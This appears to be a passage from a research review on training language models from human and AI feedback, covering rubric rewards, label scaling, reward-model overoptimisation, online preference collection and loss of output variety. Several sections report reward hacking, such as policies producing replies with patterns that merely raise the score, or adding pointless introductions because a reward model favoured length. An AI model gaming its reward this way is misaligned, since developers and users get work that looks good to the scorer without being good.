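The judge's prompt may matter too. Lee and colleagues got good results from AI labels on conversation data from the same source, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless replies. They treated helpfulness and harmlessness as separate tasks and used the prompt that worked best for each. Xu and colleagues did not tune their prompt, because a company that trains models for customers may not be allowed to see all the customers' data. The studies also used different models and training methods, so the prompt may explain only part of the difference.

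### Marking against a list of criteria

Instead of asking a model which reply is better, developers can give it a rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that a judge can check separately. In the simplest kind, every criterion is a yes-or-no question. Here is an invented rubric for the story about the bear and the seal, applied to two drafts:

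| Question | Points | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the bear go to the beach and return home? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Does the bear make friends with a seal? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Does something in the story bring them together? | 2 | No | Yes |
| Would a five-year-old understand every sentence? | 1 | Yes | No |

During training, the language model writes several drafts for the same prompt. A judge model answers the questions about each draft, and a program adds up the points and divides by the maximum to get the rubric reward. If draft A gets 3/5, or 0.6, and draft B gets 0.8, reinforcement learning makes drafts like B more likely.

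Each question is easier to answer than "Is the story good?", and a developer can see why a draft lost points. But a draft could get full marks and still be dull. The rubric also has a serious limitation for open-ended tasks, because it gives no credit for a good idea that the rubric's writer didn't think of, such as telling the story from the seal's point of view.

Chen and colleagues say that checklists consistently do better than reward models that give a single score. Two experiments from 2026 support a weaker conclusion, that rubrics help when they are good. Both derive the criteria from preference labels, so people don't have to write them.

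### Working backwards from preferences to criteria

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, first tested whether a judge benefits from rubrics that a model writes for itself. They used 300 difficult pairs of replies, in which the worse reply had the more attractive style. Without a rubric, a judge based on Qwen3-8B chose correctly 61% of the time. Rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly raised this to 75%, and rubrics that it rated poorly lowered it to 49%. A randomly chosen rubric made little difference. GPT-5's ratings took into account how well a rubric separated the better reply from the worse one, which probably exaggerates the benefit of the highly rated rubrics.

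The C2 method uses preference labels to identify helpful rubrics. For each labelled pair, a model writes 16 rubrics, and the system measures how each one changes the judge's confidence in the correct reply. Suppose the judge gives that reply a 60% chance of being correct without a rubric. A rubric that raises the chance to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. The system trains one model to write rubrics like the helpful ones and another to recognise misleading rubrics and ignore them.

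Kawabata and Sugawara compared C2 with a reward model that also reasons before it answers and that learned from the same 5,000 preference labels, but without rubrics. They used each to train language models and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares replies. Tulu 3's length-corrected win rate rose from 12.8% to 19.0% with the rubric-free reward model and to 25.0% with C2. Qwen3-8B's rose from 37.4% to 38.2% and 40.9%, respectively. The comparison is fair because both methods had the same labels, but no people judged the results.

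*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea to generated images. A vision-language model sees a pair of images and the human preference, and writes criteria that would explain the choice. The system then checks whether a judge using these criteria picks the image the human preferred, and rewrites or discards criteria that fail. A model merges the remaining criteria into one rubric for the whole task. During training, the image generator makes two images for each prompt. The one the judge prefers under the rubric gets a positive reward, and the other gets a negative one.

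On the HPDv3 test set, the best trained reward model agreed with people about pairs of images 76.9% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.6%, and Gemini with the rubric 78.3%. On MM-RewardBench2, the figures were 66.0%, 75.1% and 78.9%. Gemini with the rubric led the reward model by about 13 points on the second test, and the rubric accounted for about four of them. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller judge, improved with a rubric on both tests but still trailed the best reward model on each, so the rubric did not fully make up for the weaker judge.

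### What people still decide

Pretrained models have taken over much of the work of judging individual items. They have taken over less of the choice of criteria.

| Method | What people provided | What a model judged |
|---|---|---|
| *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* | The topic, example texts and the kinds of variety | The quality and kind of each text |
| Zhang and colleagues | A request for interestingly different skills | Which tasks were interesting |
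| Ishida and colleagues | A profile of the buyer or reader | Novelty, and quality except for books |
| Lee and colleagues | Instructions for comparing replies | Every comparison |
| Xu and colleagues | Principles, examples and 6–7% of the labels | The other comparisons |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | Preference labels for some pairs of images | The criteria and all later comparisons |

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* goes furthest in having a model write the criteria, and it needs only a small number of labelled pairs. But those labels determine which criteria survive. If the people who provided them cared about realism, the rubric will reward realism, even if nobody listed it as a criterion. People therefore still choose what is rewarded, but they can express that choice with less effort, and a developer can read and correct the resulting rubric.

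The Picbreeder experiment comes closest to removing that choice, but the model kept selecting the kinds of image it already favoured. Zhang and colleagues expected that any fixed model of what is interesting would eventually fail as a target, and proposed updating it with new human judgements as often as necessary. People would then have to keep supplying judgements, though perhaps far fewer than are needed to train a judge from scratch.

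## Do language models keep improving as human labels are added?

Experiments that varied the number of preference labels found that adding more keeps improving the model, but by smaller amounts each time. Google DeepMind found much larger gains with a method that collects labels while the model trains. Two large studies found that the gains from RLHF soon level off, but neither tested the effect of adding human preference labels. In most of this work, a model supplies the labels instead of people. The one study with millions of human votes found no steady improvement on questions of taste.

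### More practice against the same reward model

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models with between 9 billion and 200 billion parameters. They concluded that current RLHF methods "do not scale", mainly because training the policy on more prompts brought little improvement after early gains. In one experiment, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on more than 200,000 prompts. Its reward rose throughout, but its scores on maths and coding tests improved early and then hardly at all.

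Generating more replies to each prompt during reinforcement learning helped a little. The model averaged 50.7 on five tests before this training. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, it scored 52.3 after training with four replies per prompt and 53.0 with 16. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the extra replies added almost nothing, raising the score from 53.5 to 53.6. With the same reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the model being trained grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters.

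All these experiments increased the policy's training but not the number of human labels given to the reward model. Hou and colleagues trained a reward model on up to 11,000 maths questions, with labels that recorded whether each solution was correct. The model got better at picking out good solutions almost in proportion to the number of questions, and new questions helped more than extra solutions to old ones. Because the labels recorded correctness rather than preference, this result reveals little about taste, but it does suggest that the plateau arose in the policy's training.

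In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance similarly found that adding 5 million new prompts to the 1 million they already used left the overall test score unchanged at 37.7. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

To find out why, the team looked at the rewards. Their reward model compared each reply with a reference answer, which was either a correct solution or the best of several earlier replies. A score above 0.5 meant the new reply was rated better, and the policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts. But when the team read the high-scoring replies, they found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that merely raised the score.

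The team then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and started training with coding and maths. The overall score rose to 38.8. For a larger model, scores from human evaluators rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Using 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results worse. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that good prompts are scarce. Reward hacking could also explain it, because each increase beyond 10% adds prompts on which the reward model is easier to exploit.

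Scores also rose for longer on the tasks that were less prone to reward hacking. They kept rising for the whole run when a program could check the answer, for instance by running code against tests, but stopped rising after about 2,100 steps when the reward model had no correct answer to compare the response with.

### How a score can rise while quality falls

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its choices, then optimised replies against these smaller models, comparing the learned score with the gold score at every stage.

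They optimised in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Either way, true quality rose, peaked and fell while the learned score went on rising. The team measured how far the model had moved from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of its outputs before and after. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true gain was close to

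d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of six replies gives a true gain of about 0.74, and picking the best of 148 gives the maximum, 1.00. Picking the best of 22,000 gives 0.75, about the same as the best of six. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

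They give answer length as an example of the cause. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to prefer length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, beyond the point where extra length helps.

The usual precaution, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, worked no better in these experiments than stopping early. Doing without a reward model does not help either. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference labels, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO-type methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

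The gold-model experiments also make Hou and colleagues' result for larger policies less worrying. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it started out better, and its quality peaked at almost the same distance. Better models may gain less because they have less room to improve.

### What extra labels buy

More labels improved the true score and reduced overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and above that they all improved with more data. Four training passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons was much better.

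Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of extra labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have now proposed one. They argue that the best achievable gain over the starting model grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

The log M part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so even perfect use of them could only find the best of 2M. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 replies is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it. A hundred times as many replies therefore increase the best one's lead over the mean by only about half. K matters because a model that has to stay close to its starting point can't always produce the best reply.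 The developer should let K grow with log M, since a smaller K wastes labels and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. The team trained small reward models on different numbers of comparisons (M), from 600 to 300,000, and used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies to new prompts. For the smallest reward model, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best true gain, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M accounted for 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its flattening. Gains flattened in much the same way when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

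Under the formula, more labels always help, but by less and less. Going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises √log M by 1.02. Doubling to 600,000 would add only 0.10, about 9% as much. Another 500-fold increase, from 300,000 to 150 million, would add 0.79. A developer who already has a few hundred thousand labels would therefore gain little from another hundred thousand.

### Fifteen million votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used real human judgements on a much larger scale. They collected pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs and tracked their performance on 12 tests.

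| Type of test | What the reward model had to do | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 tests) | Reject well-written replies that are wrong, incomplete or off the subject | Steady improvement at every model size |
| Objective (6 tests) | Pick the correct reply in maths, coding, knowledge and instruction-following | Steady improvement for the 72-billion model, mixed results for the 7-billion model, none for the smallest |
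| Subjective (3 tests) | Pick the reply that chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 preferred | Early levelling off, or even decline, at every model size |

The adversarial result is encouraging for RLHF, since fluent but wrong replies are a common form of reward hacking. The subjective result is a concern for open-ended tasks, where people's preferences are often the only basis for judging a reply.

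The team's explanation is mainly about style. Early in training, the reward model relied heavily on length. It chose correctly on 82% of the forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Later training slowly raised the second figure, and the model's choices depended less and less on length and formatting. Chatbot users and GPT-4 often like long, heavily formatted replies, so a reward model that stops favouring them can score lower on tests based on their choices.

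Two further tests fit this explanation. In both, the reward models chose the best of 256 replies from a language model, and another AI judged the chosen replies. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value conciseness, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge gets no such instruction, it peaked at 600,000.

Style can't be the whole explanation, though. When the team adjusted the subjective tests for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three, but extra training pairs still didn't help. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the test judges disagree about more than style. People on a site for programmers vote for answers that solve the problem, so a model may learn little about what makes a story moving, even from millions of their votes.

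Labels from closer to the target did seem to help. The team also trained 72-billion-parameter models on ordinary preference datasets and tested how often they predicted the choices of chatbot users. Accuracy was 64.8% with about 7,000 comparisons, 65.1% with 100,000 and 68.1% with 800,000. Starting from the forum-trained model raised these figures to 66.7%, 66.9% and 68.9%. The datasets differ in more than size, so this isn't a clean measurement of scaling. But if it is roughly right, using about a hundred times as many labels raised accuracy by about three points. How much higher accuracy could go depends on how much the users agree with one another.

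### Collecting labels as the model changes

All these labels concern replies that somebody collected in advance. As the Atari agents showed, such labels go stale when the policy starts doing new things. Gao and colleagues worked out how much fresh ones should help. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and fits a new reward model to new labels in each. By the reinforcement-learning formula, one round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds together gain

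d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term, the benefit of the fresh labels, is zero for one round and about 1.4βd for four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances are additive. The team did not test either assumption.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, takes frequent updating much further. It starts with Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters. In each round, Gemma writes 16 replies to each of 64 prompts, and the system submits one pair per prompt for judgement. The system then adjusts the existing reward model and policy slightly, because retraining both from scratch in every round would take far too much computation, and moves on to the next 64 prompts.

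In earlier attempts at this kind of training, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented the collapse with what it calls an affirmative nudge. The reward model estimates the probability that each reply in a pair would win, and the training signal is that probability minus one half. If the better reply has a 70% chance, its signal is +0.2 and the other's is −0.2. The nudge adds a small positive amount to both. With a nudge of 0.05, for example, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15, so training encourages good replies more than it discourages bad ones.

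The system also tries to have people label the most informative pair of replies. The reward model has 100 small networks attached, and each estimates the chance that one reply would beat another. Of the 120 possible pairs among 16 replies, the system picks the one on which these estimates vary most. If all 100 estimates are 50%, the two replies are probably about equally good and a label would add little. A label is more useful when half the estimates are 90% and half are 10%, because it helps show which half is closer to the truth.

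One of the team's example prompts asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Christiano and colleagues chose clips for their robots and games in a similar way, with mixed success. Driss and colleagues found that the networks in an ensemble tend to become alike. In DeepMind's design, each estimate includes the output of a random network that never changes, which probably keeps the estimates different.

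With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline RLHF with 200,000, all of them for replies from the starting model. Frequent updating with the nudge and randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training, so the ensemble accounted for only part of the gain.

### From ten times to a thousand

Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow. They project that one million labels collected their way would be worth a billion offline labels, a gain of 1,000 times. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the starting model after n labels:

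w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^−b.

The exponent b determines how quickly the shortfall from a perfect win rate shrinks as labels are added. For the two methods to have equal shortfalls, the number of offline labels must rise as a power of the number of online labels, with that power equal to the online exponent divided by the offline one. Matching a 50-fold increase in online labels, from 20,000 to a million, requires a 5,000-fold increase in offline labels, from 200,000 to a billion. The online exponent must therefore be log 5,000 / log 50, or about 2.2, times the offline exponent. An improvement that requires 100 times as many labels offline would require only about eight times as many online.

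The tenfold gain was measured, but the 1,000-fold gain assumes that both curves keep their shape far beyond the data. The team had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so a million online labels is five times as many as it could have used, and a billion offline labels is 5,000 times as many. Over that range, small errors in the fitted exponents change the estimate a lot. If their ratio were 1.8 instead of 2.2, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The gain could also be larger than 1,000-fold. If Aouad and colleagues are right that reward grows only as √log M, the offline shortfall will eventually shrink more slowly than the fitted curve predicts, and even a billion offline labels might not match a million online ones.

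A bigger concern is that no people took part. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from human feedback, made every choice during training and then determined the final win rates. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from fitting replies to this particular reward model.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading win rates can be when the judge that labeled the training data also measures them. The study used small language models trained with DPO on labels from various AI judges. With the weakest judge, win rates often passed 90%, while accuracy on standard tests fell by more than ten percentage points in some runs. A Gemini-based judge is much harder to fool, but the DeepMind team reports no comparable check with a different judge or with people.

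The simulated judge was also unusually convenient. It sometimes chose the worse reply, but its mistakes were random and it had a single, stable set of preferences. It also answered immediately, whereas collecting 20,000 labels from people in batches of 64 would mean stopping about 313 times to wait. Finally, every task consisted of one prompt and one reply. Asghari and colleagues leave longer conversations and agents to future work, including the problem of deciding which step in a long task deserves credit.

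### Was the feedback to blame?

In theory, the number of labels needed can depend heavily on when they are collected. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of getting within an error ε of the best model. Labeling only the starting model's replies requires, in the worst case, a number of labels proportional to 1/ε², while labeling the current model's replies requires a number proportional to log(1/ε). Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as many labels with the first method but only twice as many with the second.

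The starting model may rarely write replies like the best model's, so most offline labels go to comparisons that matter little. Each round of new labels moves the model closer to the best one, so its next replies are more useful to compare. The proof requires large enough batches, people who choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and a policy of a simple mathematical form, but not a clever choice of pairs.

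The evidence for choosing pairs by a rule, rather than at random, is weaker. Oh and colleagues compared the two approaches in models of up to 7 billion parameters, using fresh replies in both cases. The rule brought no consistent improvement in win rates, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. But their rule was almost the opposite of DeepMind's. It chose the pairs that the model itself scored furthest apart, which have the most predictable winners, whereas DeepMind's system selects pairs whose winner is in dispute. Oh and colleagues also used DPO, without the separate reward model that Asghari and colleagues found essential. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt that choosing pairs always helps, but it doesn't bear on the benefit of fresh labels.

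For short tasks with a consistent judge, the earlier plateau seems to come mostly from how developers collected and used the feedback. Hou and colleagues and Shen and colleagues kept optimising against reward models that had stopped learning, the condition under which Gao and colleagues' curves turn down. The DeepMind experiments used the same judge, prompts and starting model for every method. Fresh labels, the affirmative nudge and a better choice of pairs together made each label worth more than ten offline ones.

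That explanation doesn't cover the forum votes. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on fixed sets of replies, so no policy was moving away from the data, but the models got no better at predicting subjective choices. The limit there seems to come from the feedback itself and from whose preferences it records.

DeepMind's method would probably reach the same limit with real people. Suppose half of all readers prefer the sad version of the bear story and half prefer the funny one. After enough labels, all 100 networks would predict a nearly 50% chance that a reader prefers the sad version, and the system would move on to other pairs. More labels would not help then, because a single score per story can't represent different readers' preferences.

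## Does training on average preference reduce variety?

If slightly more readers prefer a sad story about a bear to a funny one, RLHF can make the model write the sad one the great majority of the time. Language models give less varied answers after training, but in the most detailed recent measurements, most of the loss came before the preference-training stage. Several new methods restore some of the variety, but their developers rarely asked people what counts as variety.

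### How a small majority takes over

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is a constant β times the KL divergence. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty has a known form:

probability of an answer ∝ its probability under the starting model × exp(reward / β).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, and A's reward is one point higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer A to B by odds of about 2.7 to 1. With β at 0.1, the trained model favors A over B by odds of exp(10) to 1, or about 22,000 to 1.

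Now suppose that 60% of people like A and 40% like B. The reward gap is only 0.41, but the trained model still writes A 98% of the time. Always writing A would give 60% of users the answer they like. Writing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, to match the population, would lower that to 52% if each person saw only one answer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Showing everyone both answers would satisfy them all. Going with the majority is therefore reasonable for a single reply, but it is a drawback when people want several to choose from.

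The formula describes the end point of training, which real runs may not reach. Under the formula, two answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other. But a reward model rarely scores two answers exactly equally, and when β is 0.1, a chance difference of 0.2 in their scores multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by about seven.

Preference labels can also record a difference between responses that people find equally acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), 20 participants in a Malaysian study marked which of three responses to a prompt they found acceptable. They accepted two responses 140 times, all three 85 times and only one 90 times. A label that records only a single winner leaves out the other responses they accepted.

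### What narrows, and when

In an influential early study from 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's summaries more alike, both for the same text and across different texts, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of variety stage by stage in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from throughout its training. Each version answered every prompt from 15 tasks 16 times. The team measured variety in meaning as the average distance between answers in an embedding space. The table shows how much of the original model's variety remained after each stage.

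| Line of Olmo 3 | Imitating example answers | Preference training with DPO | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | 62% | 39% | 34% |

The Think line lost most of its variety by imitating just two teacher models. The Instruct line started from that narrowed model and recovered some variety by imitating a wider mix of examples, but DPO then removed much of that gain. Preference training seems to reduce variety when the model still has some to lose. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences, though, because GPT models judged some of the preference pairs.

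Other studies place the loss of variety at different stages. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety in the older OLMo 2 fell at every stage, and *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares 105 models, describes conflicting findings about when the loss happens. The loss also isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models were more varied than the texts they were meant to match, and that further imitation training could correct either too much or too little variety.

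Olmo 3 lost variety mainly in meaning. On creative-writing prompts, the Think line's average distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The stories became more similar as their wording became more varied, so anyone who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that variety had increased.

Embedding distance is a rough guide to meaning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 90 pairs of replies. Their ratings of similarity in meaning had a correlation of 0.42 with embedding similarity, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the replies sentence by sentence. People also noticed differences in form, such as whether a reply used a list, which embeddings hardly captured. Readers might therefore see a larger or smaller drop in Olmo 3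 than embeddings show.

Qiu and colleagues also compared 15 open models released between 2024 and 2026, using 25 measures of wording, meaning, structure and style. Over that period, a model's answers to the same prompt became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. Asking several models may increasingly give more variety than asking one model again.

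### Keeping more than one answer

The KL penalty does two jobs. It discourages answers that the starting model would find unlikely, and it discourages the policy from concentrating on a few answers. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the second job its own weight, α, so the best policy becomes

probability ∝ (probability under the starting model)^(β/α) × exp(reward / α).

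Standard RLHF is the case where α equals β. In the 60/40 example, with β still at 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers A's share from 98% to 88%, and raising α to 1 lowers it to 60%.

The formula treats mistakes and differences in taste the same way. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of this was random error. A model that reproduced every disagreement would also write answers that people chose by accident. The team got the best results with an α between the standard setting and full proportionality.

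The team tested Soft Preference Learning on a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured variety with embeddings and with GPT-4o-mini's ratings of sets of four replies, both automated measures that people did not check. People usually increase variety by raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each word more random but soon produces nonsense. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than temperature on all nine combinations of quality and variety measures, although quality still fell when the team pushed variety far enough. On hard maths problems, where the model had up to 128 attempts, it beat DPO by 10%, but DPO did better on easier problems.

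In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) study agents instead of chat. An agent that always buys a laptop charger through the brand's page is stuck if that page goes down. To teach it other routes, their method returns to a point partway through a successful attempt, has a larger model try different actions from there, and records which attempts succeed. Training then favours successes over failures, as DPO does, but it also sets a target for how to divide probability among the successes. If the starting model favours one successful action over another by 9 to 1, the target ratio is the square root, 3 to 1.

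For each environment, the researchers wrote rules for when two successful routes count as the same, so they could measure variety without human labels. They tested the method in a grid world, a puzzle game and a simulated online shop.

| Model | Success rate | Distinct successful routes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DPO at high temperature | 67% | 0.39 |
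| Direct Diversity Optimization | 76% | 0.40 |

DPO reduced the number of routes below that of the starting model, while the new method increased both the number of routes and the success rate. In the high-temperature row, extra randomness could recover nearly all the missing routes while lowering success by one point, so the new method's clearer advantage is its higher success rate. The new method also needs a success test and an environment that can return to an earlier state, but a program can't replay a half-written story and report which endings succeeded.

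*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, a method that does apply to stories. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different instruction such as "You are role 3". A reward model scores the answers against a quality threshold, which is set from the starting model's own answers to the prompt. Any answer that passes the threshold earns a bonus based on its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. After training, users can include the role instructions to get a varied set of answers or leave them out to get an ordinary reply.

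When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades and the starting model gave 18. When asked for a book that often appears on lists of the best books, the starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles each named a different book, but four of the titles contained the word "night".

The team also trained a discriminator, a small network that predicts whether two answers differ in meaning, and used it only to evaluate the results. A language model labelled the discriminator's training pairs by checking whether each answer implied the other. If either did not, the pair was labelled different, so an extra detail in one answer could be enough for that label. The next table gives scores before and after training on two sets of open-ended tasks.

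| Task and starting model | Embedding distance | Discriminator score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative prompts, Qwen3-8B | 0.22 → 0.47 | 0.49 → 0.54 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Creative prompts, Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.26 → 0.80 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| Creative prompts, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 4.80 → 6.17 |
| Creative prompts, GLM-4-9B | 0.41 → 0.52 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 4.14 → 2.70 |
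| Scientific hypotheses, Qwen3-8B | 0.14 → 0.55 | 0.38 → 0.48 | 4.03 → 3.80 |

Training directly rewarded embedding distance, which rose in every case. Quality rose in two cases and fell in three. With GLM-4-9B, variety as measured by the discriminator fell even though embedding distance rose, which looks like overoptimisation of embedding distance. The reward model also gave long answers higher scores, so GLM-4-9B learned to add pointless introductions. Removing them recovered only part of the lost quality.

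MoDA could use another diversity metric, including one fitted to people's similarity judgements, as in QDHF. The same training run would then combine a reward model for quality with a human-based measure of diversity. RLHF allows this, so losing variety is a weakness of the standard objective more than of learning from human feedback in general.

Human ratings provide some evidence that variety and quality can go together. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated each set of five stories on scales from 1 to 5. Stories from the paper's method, DivLM, scored 4.02 for quality and 3.87 for variety. Those from DQO, an earlier method for increasing variety, scored 4.01 and 2.82. A third method, DDPO, scored 1.79 for quality and 2.95 for variety, although automatic measures had ranked its variety higher than the raters did. Readers may give little credit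 for differences among bad stories.

### When do people want variety?

People sometimes prefer the less varied set, as most did with the astronaut pictures in Ding and colleagues' user study. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) reports a related preference for typical designs. In that study, 50 participants chose their favourites from sets of eight designs. Two designs in each set were typical of the set, so random choice would have picked a typical one 25% of the time. Participants picked one 34% of the time when the set was fairly uniform and 56% when it was varied.

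They may not have preferred the uniform set as a whole, since nobody asked them to choose between sets. But the finding suggests a problem for RLHF, because if labellers also lean towards whatever is typical of the options in front of them, the reward model will learn to favour typical answers, and a small β will magnify that preference.

Varied answers also take effort to use. Language-model users interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) often generated five to ten answers to get a sense of the range, but found long lists of them overwhelming. Still, half the participants in *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) chose the system that most strongly avoided common answers as one they would want to use, although the explanation of the technique they had just read may have influenced them.

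The value of variety depends on the task, and some of the variety that training removes is just mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% remained on one of two programming tests. In school maths, the original model got 56% of problems right on the first try, and taking the most common of its 16 answers added 24 percentage points. The Think model, which was much less varied, got 93% right on the first try.

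Variety is more useful when someone can test many attempts and keep the best, as with hard programming problems or scientific hypotheses. It also matters for contested questions, where a model with little variety may present one view as if everyone held it. On a set of prompts about values and controversial topics, the Think model lost 78% of its variety in meaning.

The conflict between preference and variety is sharpest in creative writing. Sixteen stories from the original Olmo 3 contained the equivalent of about 6.9 distinct stories, which fell to about 2.6 after training. But a GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. A parent who wants one bedtime story is probably better off with the trained model, while a magazine that needs 50 has more reason to care about the lost variety. The magazine would also have to decide whether a new plot, setting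 or tone makes a story different enough to print.

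## How reliable are the judges, human and learned?

RLHF and learned metrics both depend on judgements that are roughly right. People agree about most pairs of chat replies, but when experienced researchers compared research proposals, they at first agreed little more often than chance. Learned judges do well on material similar to their training data, but many perform near chance on other creative work. For a developer deciding whether to collect more labels, it also matters whether the judges make the same mistakes.

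### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

The people who labelled replies for InstructGPT in 2022 agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. Agreement was 63% in the chat data that Slocum and colleagues used.

These agreement figures can make individual labellers look less accurate than they are. Suppose every pair has a right answer and labellers make mistakes independently. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right 84% of the time, they agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. The majority of five labellers would be right about 97% of the time. A reward model fits one set of scores to thousands of labels, which averages them in a similar way, so it can be more accurate than the people who labelled its training data.

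Averaging labellers' votes makes a shared bias worse. Suppose one reply is worse but longer, and each labeller has a 60% chance of choosing it because of its length. A majority of five labellers will choose it 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 will choose it 98% of the time. Agreement rates don't reveal the problem, because labellers with the same bias agree more often.

Both calculations assume that one reply really is better, which isn't so when readers simply like different stories.

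### How people come to share a mistake

Labellers' mistakes stop being independent if they all ask the same chatbot. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that multiple contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, according to *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026). OpenAI has "thousands and thousands" of such contractors, so the firings don't show how much of its data was affected.

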